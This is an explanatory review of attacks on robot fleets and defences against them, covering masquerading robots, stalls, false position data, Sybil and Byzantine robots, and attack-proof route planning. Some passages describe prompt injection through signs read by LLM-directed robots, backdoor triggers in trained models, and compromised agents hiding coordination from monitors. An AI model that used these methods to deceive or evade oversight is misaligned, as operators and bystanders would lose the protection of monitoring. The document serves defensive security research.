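At step 2, both robots try to enter the middle cell. If A gets in, it stays there permanently because that cell is its goal, and B has no other way across. After a single one-step stall, the plan has no valid continuation.

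This takes some bad luck or bad management, because the example assumes that A carries on as if nothing had happened and that an adversary decides who goes first when two robots want the same cell. If A waited for a step, B would get through and both robots would finish after three steps. In a real warehouse, the controller could also order A to back out. Still, the example shows how a plan can depend on the exact order in which robots use a cell. It would also confuse an investigator, who would find B waiting behind A and might well blame A.

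In a second example, the stall also delays other robots. Three robots cross a triangle of cells at the same moment, each moving into the cell that another is leaving. When one stalls, the other two can't move either. All three then reach the next crossings a step late and meet traffic that they would otherwise have just missed. If that traffic goes first, the whole plan takes at least two steps longer. Fioravantes and colleagues point out that with longer lines of crossing robots, a one-step stall can add any number of extra steps.

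### Why repairing the plan is hard

After a stall, the controller might try to keep the original finishing time by making a few other robots wait at the right moments. Fioravantes and colleagues proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a floor plan, with two robots for each true-or-false variable. Exactly one robot in each pair has to wait, and the fleet can finish on time only if the choice of waiting robots solves the puzzle.

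NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and most real ones are easier. Zahrádka and colleagues had a planner compute new routes for simulated fleets of 5 to 25 robots. With a monitoring program timing the replanning, the median planning time was 80 milliseconds, but the average was over 8 seconds because the planner took up to 90 seconds in rare cases. A fleet that stands still for that long while the controller computes new routes loses far more time than it lost to the original stall.

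Planners that work out all the routes together generally can't redo one robot's route separately, as Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding*. So one late robot may force the controller to replan every robot's route.

Fioravantes and colleagues propose replacing the central repair with a simple rule. A robot that is on time gives way to one that is late, waits one step, and from then on counts as late. After a single stall, every late robot is exactly one step behind, so two late robots keep the spacing they had in the original plan and can't get in each other's way. The whole plan takes one step longer.

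To handle repeated stalls, a counter at each cell records how many robots have been there. A robot enters only when the count shows that every robot scheduled before it has passed through. With this rule, k one-step stalls delay the finish by at most k steps, even if an adversary chooses which robots stall and when.

The guarantee therefore covers a compromised robot that does nothing worse than stall occasionally. But it requires every robot to follow the rule, and a compromised robot could refuse to give way. It could also stay where it is, so that k increases with every step and the guarantee becomes very weak.

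### Why an honest fault shows the least an attacker could do

An attacker who controls a robot's software can stop it anywhere and at any time that a flat battery or a slipping wheel could, and so can do any harm that such a fault can. An attacker who also knows the plan can pick the junction where a stop holds up the most traffic, and can do it again the next day. Measurements of accidental delays therefore give a lower bound on the delay that a well-chosen deliberate stop could cause.

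(A particular attack may still do less harm than a particular accident. An attacker who knows little about the plan might stop in an empty aisle. Repetition also has a price, because a robot that breaks down at the busiest junction every day will soon be in the repair shop.)

In the system that Zahrádka and colleagues measured, a server keeps the robots from colliding by preserving the planned order at every crossing. If robot 12 is due to cross before robot 7, robot 7 waits until robot 12 reports that it has finished. This is safe however late robot 12 is, as long as it arrives eventually. But robot 7's delay can hold up robot 9, and in extreme cases the delays spread to the whole fleet.

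In 1,300 simulated experiments on how much replanning helps, a person stepped into the path of a randomly chosen robot for seven seconds. The monitoring program predicted that a new plan would help in only about a third of them. In those cases, replanning recovered only about 27% of the lost time on average, compared with 7% for replanning at a random moment. An attacker could presumably do more damage by carefully choosing where the robot stops.

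In the same design, a false report could add to the effects of a stall. Zahrádka and colleagues also built a laboratory fleet of seven robots. The server that controls them has no data on their positions and relies on each robot to report when it has completed a move. The robots detect each other only through a bumper, which makes them pause when they hit something.

The study doesn't consider attackers, but it seems clear that a compromised robot would hold up every robot scheduled to follow it if it never reported finishing a move. If the robot reported leaving a cell while still standing in it, the server could send the next robot into that cell and cause a collision.

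### When the safety response does the damage

A robot that appears to have broken down may also set off an emergency stop. Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen report in *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) that, in practice, one malfunctioning robot can halt an entire fleet. They simulated 15 robots doing transport jobs on a 50 × 50 grid for 1,000 steps, with an incident on the floor. The fleet lost about 175 jobs when all the robots stopped, but only 10 to 16 when the controller closed off just the affected area.

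The difference is partly due to the set-up. The simulated stop always took up at least the last two thirds of the run, whereas a real operator might restart the fleet within minutes. Still, an attacker wouldn't need to block many robots if one convincing breakdown made the operator stop all of them.

Closing off a small area works well when a robot has really broken down. In the simplest version, any robot whose route leads into the closed area drives in and stops there, so the fleet typically loses the use of one or two robots. But the method relies on robots staying inside the area, and a compromised robot could drive out again.

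Ogorelysheva and colleagues also tested a version in which robots go around the closed area, and proved that they won't collide if they normally stay far enough apart. When the closed area is a single cell, they must stay at least 17 cells apart. Only about five robots could then work at once, and the fleet finished about 74 jobs instead of about 210, which would be a large loss if attacks are rare.

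### Small errors in reported positions

Some fleets have no central route plan. Each robot steers towards its own goal and avoids its neighbours as it meets them, so a wrong position for one robot can directly change how another moves.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) is a well-known method of this kind. Each robot works out which speeds and directions would lead to a collision if its neighbour kept going as before. It then makes half of the correction needed to avoid the collision and relies on the neighbour to make the other half.

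Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020) introduced a newer method, *GLAS*. They trained a neural network to imitate a central planner's routes using only the relative positions of nearby robots and obstacles, and combined it with a safety module that keeps the robots apart. In their simulations, GLAS had a 20% higher success rate than ORCA. They also proved that the safety module prevents collisions, but the proof assumes that the relative positions are correct.

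With ORCA, an error of a few centimetres could matter. Suppose robot A is driving east and robot B is coming the other way, 5 cm south of A's line. Normally A would move a little north and B a little south, and they would pass safely. But if B reports that it is 5 cm north of A's line, A moves south to avoid it. B knows its true position, so it moves south too, and the robots remain in each other's way. They recalculate many times a second, so they may still avoid a collision, but they have less room and time to do so.

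*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) presents Raven, a tool that searches for such errors automatically. Raven expresses an attacker's aim, such as herding robots in a certain direction, in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. It then uses randomised optimisation to look for false data that would achieve that aim, favouring attacks that shift positions as little as possible and inject the fewest false values. For an attack to be stealthy, the false values must also stay within the sensors' normal error and be consistent over time, so that a robot doesn't appear to jump across the room.

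Yeke and colleagues tested Raven against ORCA and GLAS in a numerical simulator, in a more realistic simulator and on small Crazyflie quadcopters. They found that a single false value could push robots off course or make them collide. They identified five design flaws in the two algorithms and proposed countermeasures.

These results suggest that a disguised robot will be hard to catch by looking for odd values in its reports. A monitor that ignores small errors will miss the attack, while one that reacts to them will keep raising false alarms over ordinary sensor noise. A single false value also gives the monitor no pattern to detect.

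### False positions in other robots' names

In the examples so far, a robot could do harm while using its own identity. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when compromised robots also send messages in the names of others. The paper is mainly about a hardware defence, but it first surveys 34 published methods for coordinating robots. All 34 had some version of the same weakness, in that the group acts on information from individual robots that the others can't easily check.

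The harm an attacker could do this way depends on the robots' job. In a warehouse, compromised robots could delay deliveries, block other robots or put goods in the wrong place. Compromised robots guarding a perimeter could open a gap in it by falsely reporting where intruders are coming from, and those following a target could send the others to look elsewhere while it escapes. Gandhi and colleagues found these weaknesses by examining the methods rather than attacking each one, so their survey shows how common the problem is but not how much damage it would do.

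Researchers have simulated in detail an attack on one method, the Olfati-Saber flocking protocol, in which robots travel as a group by following rules that act like springs. The destination pulls each robot forwards, while obstacles and robots that are too close push it away. The robots tell each other their positions by radio.

Gandhi and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 robots that reached their destination through a grid of obstacles when there was no attack. In the attack, 10 compromised robots posed as other members of the flock and falsely reported that those members were between the healthy robots and the destination. The healthy robots stayed back to avoid colliding with robots that weren't there. The attack affected even robots that had no radio contact with the attackers, because they were reacting to neighbours that did.

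In a simulation, one attacker was enough to disrupt a smaller flock of 25 robots. Without an attacker, the flock reached its destination in about 150 seconds. When one robot began sending false messages after 15 seconds, the others were still keeping their distance at the end of the run. Gandhi and colleagues describe the attack as fairly unsophisticated and treat the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

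This is a masquerade in the older sense, since the attackers use stolen identities. Digital signatures would stop the 10 compromised robots from inventing positions for the other 115, though they could still lie about their own positions.

### What the attacker must fake

The attacks differ in how much deception they need and in what an investigator could find afterwards.

| Attack | What the attacker must fake | What people notice | What evidence remains |
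| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret trip into a forbidden zone | The robot's own position throughout the detour | Nothing, if it succeeds | A missing or unexpected sighting, if another robot was near enough |
| Stopping or blocking | Only the reason for stopping | Queues and late deliveries | Accurate records of where and when the robot stopped |
| Slightly wrong position | A position, by less than the normal sensor error | A swerve or a collision | A small discrepancy that looks like noise |
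| Positions in other robots' names | Other robots' identities and positions | A group that won't approach its goal | Conflicting positions for the same robot, and empty floor at the false one |

Impersonating other robots can hold up an entire flock, but it also leaves the clearest evidence. In the flocking simulation, the healthy robots kept broadcasting their true positions, so each impersonated robot appeared to be in two places. The robots following the protocol could not tell which message was genuine, but a camera over the floor could have shown which position was real.

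Stopping at a junction takes the least deception, and checking the robot's reported position won't expose the attack because the position is true. An investigator would have to compare many stops, for example to see whether one robot breaks down at busy junctions more often than chance would explain. An attacker who needs only one badly timed stop would leave no such pattern.

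## What do researchers assume about the attacker?

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker a threat model. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that a threat model specifies who might attack a system and why, what the attacker can do, and what the system should guarantee despite an attack. Whether a route plan is secure depends on the threat model.

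Threat models for physical masquerade attacks vary in what the attacker controls, what they know, how much risk they accept, how many robots they hold, and whether those robots can coordinate. In 2019, Wardega and colleagues distinguished attackers by their knowledge, and in 2023 they distinguished them by their tolerance for risk.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | When the robot leaves its route | Compromised robots |
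| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-information (2019) | Every robot's route and every scheduled sighting | When a path exists that changes no other robot's report | One |
| Partial-information (2019) | Only the compromised robot's own route | Not specified | One |
| Stealthy (2023) | The announced part of every robot's route | Only when success and secrecy are certain | One or more, with no coordination |
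| Bold (2023) | The announced part of every robot's route | Even at some risk of detection | One or more, with no coordination |

### What the attacker controls

All four attackers fully control the compromised robot's software. Wardega and colleagues present this as the minimum power an attacker has, but their analysis doesn't cover attackers with more. In particular, they assume that the central controller is trustworthy. An attacker who took over the controller could send any robot anywhere and ignore every sighting.

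An attacker could plausibly take control of the computer that receives the robots' reports about one another, and then monitoring by other robots wouldn't help. *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet*, by Md Nur, describes a report by Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, on whether hackers who breach one robot, or the systems that support it, could reach a whole fleet. The main worry is weak security in those shared systems.

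The assumption that a compromised robot is no faster than before is reasonable if the motor sets the speed limit. But if software sets the limit, perhaps a low one because people work nearby, an attacker who controls the software can presumably raise it. Suppose witnesses see a robot twice at the same spot, 10 seconds apart. At 1 metre per second, it can go 5 metres away and come back in time. At 1.5 metres per second, it can go 7.5 metres, so it could reach a forbidden zone 6 metres away that a defender who assumed the lower speed would consider safe. A careful defender would use the motor's maximum speed.

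Yang and Tron also simplify by assuming that a robot can change its speed and direction instantly. This errs on the safe side, because a heavy warehouse robot has to brake and turn and so can't get quite as far between two sightings as their calculation allows.

### How a robot comes to be compromised

Most researchers who study masquerade attacks assume the attacker has already taken over and don't examine how. But the method of takeover affects how much control the attacker gets and over how many robots.

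One way to take over a robot is through a software flaw. In September 2025, researchers disclosed UniPwn, a set of Bluetooth vulnerabilities in four-legged and humanoid robots from a major manufacturer, according to *Defending the Robotic Brain*, a blog post by the security company VicOne. The flaws were "wormable", meaning an infected robot could infect others. An attacker who gets in this way may soon control many robots of the same model.

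An attacker might also gain physical access to a robot, for example during a repair. Enclosed sites such as warehouses allow strict physical security, as Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) note in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*. Robots that patrol or search outdoors are harder to guard, and even at an enclosed site a dishonest technician could tamper with a robot. Someone who can open up a robot might also add parts that the models don't allow the attacker to have, such as a faster motor or another robot's identifying marker.

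An attacker can even compromise a robot before it is delivered. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, includes backdoors among the threats, which are hidden triggers in a trained AI model that set off harmful behaviour. In a hypothetical example from VicOne, a development team adopts an open-source model that seems fully tested. Months later, a trigger object comes into the camera's view and the robot carries out a harmful sequence of actions, although nobody has broken in at that moment. This attacker may have much less control than the masquerade models assume, because behaviour fixed during training can't easily take account of where the witnesses will be at a given time.

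Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the robot's software at all. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023), in *How Physicality Enables Trust*, distinguish between a device that lies about its location and a healthy device that receives false location signals from someone else. If an attacker fed robot 12 such signals, it could drive into a closed area while its own position estimate put it in aisle 4. It would report aisle 4 too, with its software working exactly as designed. Co-observation should still catch this if another robot passes by. (Satellite positioning doesn't usually work indoors, so in a warehouse the attacker would have to falsify whatever signals the robots use instead.)

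Attackers can also use hostile text to change what robots do if the robots are directed by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) considers text hidden in a task instruction and text on a printed sign that the robot's camera reads. It assumes the attacker knows only that the robots use a language model, what their surroundings look like, and what the robots are called. In simulation, hostile text led robots to take harmful actions. However, the researchers put the sign text straight into the model's input instead of having a camera read it, so their success rates for signs are an upper limit. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with no filter for hostile input.

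A masquerade requires more than one harmful action, because the robot must time its detour and send false positions throughout. Nagaraja and colleagues' attacker, however, has no control over the robot once the robot has started. A sign might well send a robot into a forbidden zone, but the robot would probably report its position truthfully. Conventional route planners don't read text, so a fleet that uses one isn't vulnerable to such signs unless language models direct some other part of the system.

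Nagaraja and colleagues found that a compromised robot could mislead its teammates. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) examines how much one such robot can harm a team's work before anyone can detect it.

### What the attacker knows

The full-information attacker described in 2019 knows every robot's route, so it knows when other robots should see the compromised one. It also knows the sensors' properties, such as how close a healthy robot must be to report a sighting. The partial-information attacker knows only the compromised robot's own route and has to guess where the other robots will be. Wardega and colleagues tested only the full-information attacker and left weaker ones for later work.

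Assuming a very knowledgeable attacker is cautious. If a plan leaves no undetected path into the forbidden zone, no attacker can find one, whether through knowledge or by luck. So a plan that is secure against the full-information attacker is also secure against the partial-information one.

Even if an undetected path exists, an attacker who knew only one route might never find it, or might try a different path and be seen. So a poorly informed attacker's success rate would probably be much lower than the 2019 vulnerability rates.

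### Would one robot know the others' routes?

Wardega and colleagues assumed in 2023 that every compromised robot knows the announced moves of the whole fleet. But a robot in a centrally planned warehouse needs only its own route to drive around. It doesn't need the observation schedule either, since it can report every robot it sees and let the controller check the reports. Wardega and colleagues give reasons for announcing many steps at a time, such as network delays and robustness to faults, but these justify only telling a robot more of its own route, not the routes of other robots.

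Some designs need robots to share plans. In Yang and Tron's 2025 system, robots travel in small teams, and the members of each team share a planned route. One robot may leave to deal with an unexpected task if it can rejoin the team in time. Each robot stores a table that gives the latest safe time for rejoining for every point on the route, so its teammates can work out when to expect it back without exchanging messages. But an attacker who takes over one robot also gets the table, and so learns how long the robot can be away from each point before its teammates expect it.

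An attacker can also learn about routes from the compromised robot's own camera, which shows which robots are nearby. If the robot's software stores these observations, a few weeks of ordinary work would reveal which aisles are busy and which are usually empty. Warehouse routes change with the orders, so old observations are only a rough guide.

A realistic attacker in a central fleet probably knows one route exactly, sees the nearest robots, and has a rough idea of the rest, which puts it between the two 2019 models. Assuming full information still makes sense for a defender who wants a guarantee, because it is hard to be sure what an attacker has found out, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often attacks would succeed.

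### How much risk the attacker accepts

A stealthy attacker deviates from its plan only if it is certain it won't be caught. In an example from Wardega and colleagues, a compromised robot has found a detour through a forbidden area, but the controller hasn't yet announced all the moves of a second robot nearby. If the second robot turns north at step 3, it will see the compromised robot out of place. That possibility is enough to make a stealthy attacker give up the detour, while a bold attacker heads for the forbidden area anyway and keeps to the scheduled sightings as well as it can, given the moves announced so far.

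There is a lot of room between these two. Let p be the attacker's estimated chance of success without detection, G the value of success, and L the cost of being caught. An attacker who simply weighs gains against losses will deviate if

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

If being caught is nine times as bad as success is good, the attacker goes ahead whenever the chance of success, p, is above 90%. The stealthy attacker insists on p = 1, as if no gain could justify even a tiny risk of being caught. That might be close to true of a spy who hopes to use the same robot for months, but probably not of a thief who needs it once.

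The 2023 defence guarantees security only against stealthy attackers, while against bold ones it just improves the chance of detection. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who would accept a 1% risk of detection, although such an attacker is stealthy in the everyday sense. This attacker might also be able to estimate p fairly well, for instance by running an ordinary route planner many times and counting how often the second robot turns north.

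How much attackers know also affects how much risk they must take. A partial-information attacker, who knows only one robot's route, can hardly ever be certain that no witness will come by, so this attacker is dangerous in practice only if bold enough to risk being seen.

All four attackers care about being caught. But a saboteur who wants to injure someone or wreck a machine may only need to get the robot to its target before anyone can stop it. In the earlier grid example, robot 7 sees robot 12 at step 2, and another robot is due to see robot 12 at step 5. Robot 12 can reach the forbidden cell in three moves, so it is already inside when the missed sighting raises the alarm at step 5. A stop command might not help then, because it goes to software that the attacker controls. Co-observation is a good deterrent against an attacker who values secrecy, but its usefulness against a saboteur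 depends on how early the alarm comes and whether anything can physically stop the robot.

### Several compromised robots that cannot coordinate

In the 2019 model, only one robot is compromised. Wardega and colleagues noted at the time that several compromised robots could collude, and that defenders would then need new strategies. Their 2023 model allows any number of compromised robots, but these robots don't know which others are compromised and can't coordinate.

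Wardega and colleagues justify this by arguing that the operator of a centrally controlled fleet monitors the messages that robots send through the normal channels and would detect other network traffic in the area. They also assume that the robots have no hidden means of communication.

The assumption makes the security check much simpler. A compromised robot that knows nothing about the others must allow that they may all be honest. The controller can therefore test the robots one at a time, each time treating one as compromised and the rest as healthy. If no robot could be certain of deviating alone undetected, no stealthy attacker will try it, however many robots are compromised. The simulations of bold attackers also had only one robot attacking at a time.

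However, robots can coordinate without exchanging any messages. Suppose that one person has taken over robots 7 and 12 and has stored that fact in both robots' software beforehand. The plan requires robot 7 to observe robot 12 at (3,1) at step 5. Robot 7 will report the sighting whether or not robot 12 is there, so robot 12 can use the time for its detour. Robot 7 needs no information about the detour. It only has to send the report that the plan implies, as it would anyway to pass as healthy. Network monitoring would not detect the coordination, because the robots send no extra messages.

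The 2023 guarantee therefore depends less on radio silence than on the compromised robots not knowing about each other, which is hard to count on. That assumption would hold for two unrelated attackers who happened to break into the same fleet, but not for one attacker who broke into several robots through the same flaw and kept a list of them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that when several machines are compromised, security researchers usually assume the worst, that a single powerful adversary controls all of them.

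Monitoring may not stop messages either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that AI agents could hide coordination in ordinary-looking communication, so that even someone who reads every message can't detect it. Their warning covers AI agents in general, and simple warehouse robots that send short, fixed-format reports have less room to hide messages. But robots with cameras could also signal through their movements, for example by stopping slightly to the left or right within a cell.

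Wardega and colleagues made the opposite assumption in another paper from the same month, January 2023. In that paper, which deals with swarms that have no central controller, compromised robots can coordinate freely during the attack. The difference makes some sense, since robots in such a swarm communicate constantly as part of their work. But a list stored in advance would work just as well in a warehouse, so defences for centrally controlled fleets also need to allow for witnesses that lie.

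### How the masquerade compares with related attacks

Several other threat models for robots overlap with the masquerade. Each makes a particular kind of defence useless.

| Attacker | Main assumptions | Defence that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical masquerade | Controls a fleet robot's software but can't exceed its usual speed; the witnesses are honest | Comparing self-reports with the plan, even if the robots sign them |
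| Byzantine robots | An unknown group of robots may do or report anything, and may work together | Believing any single witness |
| Sybil attack | One attacker can appear as many participants | Majority votes and averages |
| False-data injection | Can alter some of the data that robots rely on, by amounts within normal sensor error | Alarms that ignore small errors |
| Outside intruder | Belongs to no fleet; all the robots are trustworthy | Any check on the fleet's own robots |

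Byzantine robots are the most general case, because a masquerading robot is also Byzantine in the broad sense. In an example from Wardega and colleagues, seven robots track a target and two of them report false locations for it. Healthy robots drive there and find nothing. The harm comes from how the other robots respond to the false reports, whereas in a masquerade it comes from where the compromised robot itself goes. Gandhi and colleagues point out that classic defences against Byzantine faults assume machines affect each other only through messages, but robots can also get in each other's way.

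Researchers don't all use "Byzantine" in the same way. Gil and colleagues call an attacker Byzantine only if it can send different false values to different neighbours, and "malicious" if it has to send the same false value to all of them. By their definition, a robot that reports only to a central controller can't be Byzantine, because it has only one recipient.

In a Sybil attack, the attacker invents robots that don't exist. Gil and colleagues describe two drones that provide communications for robots on the ground and position themselves close to the robots' reported locations. If an attacker invents a group of robots in one place, one drone moves there, away from the real robots that need it. A closed fleet can largely prevent this by having a trusted authority issue every robot's identity, as Wardega and colleagues assume for their swarms. Attackers can still steal keys, and Wardega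 and colleagues count a robot as compromised if the attacker holds its secret key, even if the robot itself works perfectly.

A masquerading robot may be many metres from where it claims to be, which is easy to spot for anyone who sees it. False-data injection, such as the herding attacks that Yeke and colleagues generated, can involve reported positions that are almost right, so a witness may see nothing wrong.

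The idea of an outside intruder comes from research on robot patrols, for example someone trying to cross a perimeter while robots circle it. Wardega and colleagues note that such intruders may have no, partial or full knowledge of the patrol system. They had already observed in 2019 that their partial-information attacker faces much the same problem as an intruder evading a patrol, since both have to guess where the guards will be.

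Defenders can make that guess harder by acting at random. In the "security games" that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues review, the defender commits to a randomised strategy and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on this idea. Randomness helps even if the attacker knows the strategy, because they still don't know what the defender will do on a given day. A warehouse fleet can vary its routes less, because its robots have deliveries to make. It also can't hide all its plans from an insider, because the controller has to tell a compromised robot at least its own next move.

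## Can routes be planned so that every dangerous deviation is seen?

For a small fleet on a small map, a planner can find routes that expose every dangerous deviation. In 2019, Wardega and colleagues turned their definition of a successful attack into a requirement for the planner. The routes still had to bring every robot to its goal without collisions, but they also had to ensure that no compromised robot could enter a forbidden zone without changing what another robot reports. The researchers called this problem attack-proof MAPF.

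### One plan against every path

An attack-proof MAPF problem consists of an ordinary MAPF problem M, the observation function φ, which determines when one robot can see another, and the set of forbidden cells Ξ. A solution is a plan x that solves M and for which Attack-MAPF has no solution. Wardega and colleagues wrote this as a single formula:

∃x ∀y (IsPlan(x) ∧ ¬Attacks(y, x)).

In words, the condition requires a valid plan x for the whole fleet such that no path y taken by one robot is a successful attack on it. Because y can begin at any robot's starting cell, the plan has to hold whichever robot is compromised, as Wardega and colleagues note in their short conference paper. The condition covers only one attacker and assumes that the other robots report honestly.

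Because "there is a plan" comes before "whatever path" in the formula, a single plan has to withstand every path. If the order were reversed, the formula would require only that each attack has some plan that stops it. That would be little use to a controller, which has to send out one plan before the attacker's path is known.

A program can't simply try every path against every plan. With five possible moves per step, one robot has about 95 trillion sequences of moves over 20 steps. Solvers for this kind of formula usually alternate between planning and attacking instead:

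1. Find any valid plan.
2. Search for an attack on it. If there is none, the plan is attack-proof.
3. If there is an attack, add a condition that the plan must defeat that particular path.
4. Find a plan that meets all the conditions so far, and go back to step 2.

Suppose that step 2 finds the detour from the earlier grid example, in which robot 12 enters cell (3,2) between two sightings. The new plan could send another robot through a cell on the detour when robot 12 would be there, schedule a sighting that robot 12 would miss by taking the detour, or bring another robot close enough to see robot 12 where it shouldn't be. A plan that does none of these still allows the detour, so the new condition rules out all such plans, including many that the solver hasn't examined yet.

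On a grid with a deadline, the number of paths is finite, so the loop must end, either with an attack-proof plan or with a proof that none exists. Computer scientists call such a method complete.

The search for attacks in step 2 is probably the easy part. Whether robot 12 can be in a given cell at a given time step without changing another robot's report depends only on the cell, the time step and the plan. A program can therefore mark the cells that are safe for the attacker at each time step, then work forward from the start to find which of them the robot can reach. A 15 × 15 grid and a 40-step plan give only 9,000 combinations of cell and time step, or twice that if the program also records whether the robot has already been in the forbidden zone.

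Wardega and colleagues used a general-purpose solver even for this part because they wanted a method that could handle attackers with other aims, such as staying in a place for a certain time. Finding an attack-proof plan is harder, since planning routes to meet a deadline is already difficult without any security requirement. They did not establish exactly how difficult the attack-proof version is.

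### How often the 2019 planner succeeded

Wardega and colleagues tested the method on 250 random problems, 50 in each of five settings. They allowed 20 minutes to find an ordinary plan, 20 minutes to find an attack on it and two hours to find an attack-proof plan. The attack-proof plan could finish up to five steps after the original deadline, since robots may have to go out of their way to see each other.

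| Grid | Robots | Obstacles | Ordinary plan already safe | Secured | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 43 |
| All | | | 26 | 90 | 134 |

The fleet got an attack-proof plan in 116 of the 250 problems, 90 of them only because of the new method. The solver ran out of time on the other 134. It never proved that a problem had no attack-proof plan, so nobody knows how many of the 134 were impossible and how many needed more time. Impossible problems could well be among the slowest, because the solver has to rule out every plan before it can stop.

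Adding robots didn't help on the 10 × 10 grids with 15 obstacles, where the number of secured plans fell from 16 with three robots to 11 with five. Each extra robot can observe the others, but it is also a possible attacker, so the plan must ensure that any dangerous deviation it could make would be seen. The solver must also fit more routes together.

These experiments ran on a desktop computer from the late 2010s, and a modern machine would presumably do better. But Yang and Tron point out in *Multi-Agent Path Planning Under Observation Schedule Constraints* that the solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra robot doubled the time, for example, a computer ten times as fast could handle only about three more robots. The 2023 simulations of bold attackers used fleets of up to 100 robots on 32 × 32 grids, far beyond anything in the table.

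Fast ordinary planners save time by planning each robot's route separately and repairing conflicts as they arise. Wardega and colleagues doubted that this would work for attack-proof plans. To repair a collision, the planner only has to ban one of two robots from a cell. A missing sighting is harder to repair because the planner has to decide which robot should be the witness and where and when the two should meet. The witness's new route may also allow an attack elsewhere.

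The stricter 2023 check, which also compares cells, might have made the problems somewhat easier, because more plans would count as attack-proof and the solver might find one sooner.

Secure plans can also involve long detours. In some special tests where the robots had goals in different rooms, Wardega and colleagues found that the robots had to travel together for much of the way. Suppose robot 7 accompanies robot 12 to its room and then drives to its own. This makes robot 7's trip longer, and its last stretch alone is safe only if the forbidden zone is too far away to reach before the plan ends. Wardega and colleagues left measuring how much time or distance attack-proof plans add for later work.

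### How far can a robot stray between two sightings?

Real robots move continuously rather than from cell to cell, and their work may involve more than reaching a goal. In 2020, Yang and Tron built a planner for continuous movement that could also handle tasks such as mapping a room. It could make two robots meet at a set time, but it didn't limit where they could go between meetings, so a compromised robot might visit a forbidden zone and still make every meeting on time. Yang and Tron added that limit in 2021.

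They used the fact that two sightings and a top speed determine how far a robot can stray. To reach the second sighting on time, the robot must stay inside an ellipse whose foci are the locations of the two sightings. From any point on the ellipse, the distances to the two foci add up to the farthest the robot can drive in the time available.

Let the sightings be at q₁ at time t₁ and at q₂ at time t₂, and let v be the robot's top speed. The ellipse contains every point q for which

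d(q₁, q) + d(q, q₂) < 2a, where a = v(t₂ − t₁)/2.

Here d is the straight-line distance and 2a is the length of the string. If c is half the distance between the two sightings, the ellipse has a half-width of b = √(a² − c²), which is how far it extends to each side of the line between them.

For example, suppose witnesses are due to see a robot at two points 4 m apart, with 10 steps between the sightings, and the robot can drive 0.5 m per step. It can cover 5 m in that time, so a is 2.5 m and c is 2 m. The half-width is √(6.25 − 4) = 1.5 m.

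If a forbidden point lies 1.4 m to one side of the midpoint, the trip from the first sighting to that point and on to the second sighting is 4.88 m, so the robot has time for it. If the point is 1.6 m to the side, the trip is 5.12 m, and the robot will be late for the second sighting.

A compromised robot could still reach the point 1.6 m away during the sixth step, but the alarm would come only when the robot missed the sighting at step 10.

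The half-width is very sensitive to spare time:

| Steps between sightings 4 m apart | Distance the robot can drive | Half-width of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4.0 m | 0 m |
| 9 | 4.5 m | 1.03 m |
| 10 | 5.0 m | 1.50 m |
| 11 | 5.5 m | 1.89 m |
| 12 | 6.0 m | 2.24 m |

One spare step lets the robot stray more than a metre from its route. Even 10 cm of spare driving distance would let it stray 45 cm, because a slightly bent path is barely longer than a straight one.

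If a witness also sees the robot at the midpoint at step 5, the single ellipse becomes two smaller ones, each with a half-width of 0.75 m.

The ellipse slightly overestimates where the robot can go. It ignores obstacles, for instance, so it may include a spot behind a wall that the robot couldn't reach in time. The planner will therefore sometimes reject a secure route. Yang and Tron accept this because the ellipse still covers everywhere the robot could reach, as long as the attacker can't raise the robot's top speed.

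### Moving the ellipses off the forbidden zones

Checking a finished route against the ellipses is simple. The planner also has to find routes that pass the check, and for this Yang and Tron used a technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It starts with rough routes, which may break some of the rules, and improves them in rounds:

1. It adjusts the routes to do the task better, for example to map the room more accurately, while keeping them close to the corrections from the previous round.
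2. It works out a correction for each broken rule separately. If a robot would have to drive 0.7 m in a step and the limit is 0.5 m, the correction is a 0.5 m step in the same direction. If two robots are too far apart to see each other at a scheduled meeting, the correction brings them just close enough.
3. It keeps a running total of the remaining violations, so that a rule that stays broken has more influence in the next round.

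For an ellipse, the planner measures how far inside the edge the forbidden point lies and corrects the route by reducing that distance to zero. Yang and Tron worked out how this distance changes when either sighting point moves. The optimiser uses this to determine which way to shift the two sighting points, and the routes move with them.

In the example with the forbidden point 1.4 m from the midpoint, the point is 10 cm inside the ellipse. The times and the top speed are fixed, so the robot can still drive at most 5 m between sightings, but the optimiser can move the sighting points. If it moves each one 8 cm outwards, the robot needs more of its time to get from one to the other, and the ellipse's half-width shrinks to 1.39 m, which leaves the forbidden point just outside. The optimiser can also shift both sighting points a little more than 10 cm away from the forbidden point. Either way,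 the witness's route has to change too, which moves the witness's own ellipses.

A forbidden zone with straight sides requires a similar test for each side. The planner must also keep the sighting points out of the zone, because an ellipse entirely inside it wouldn't touch any side.

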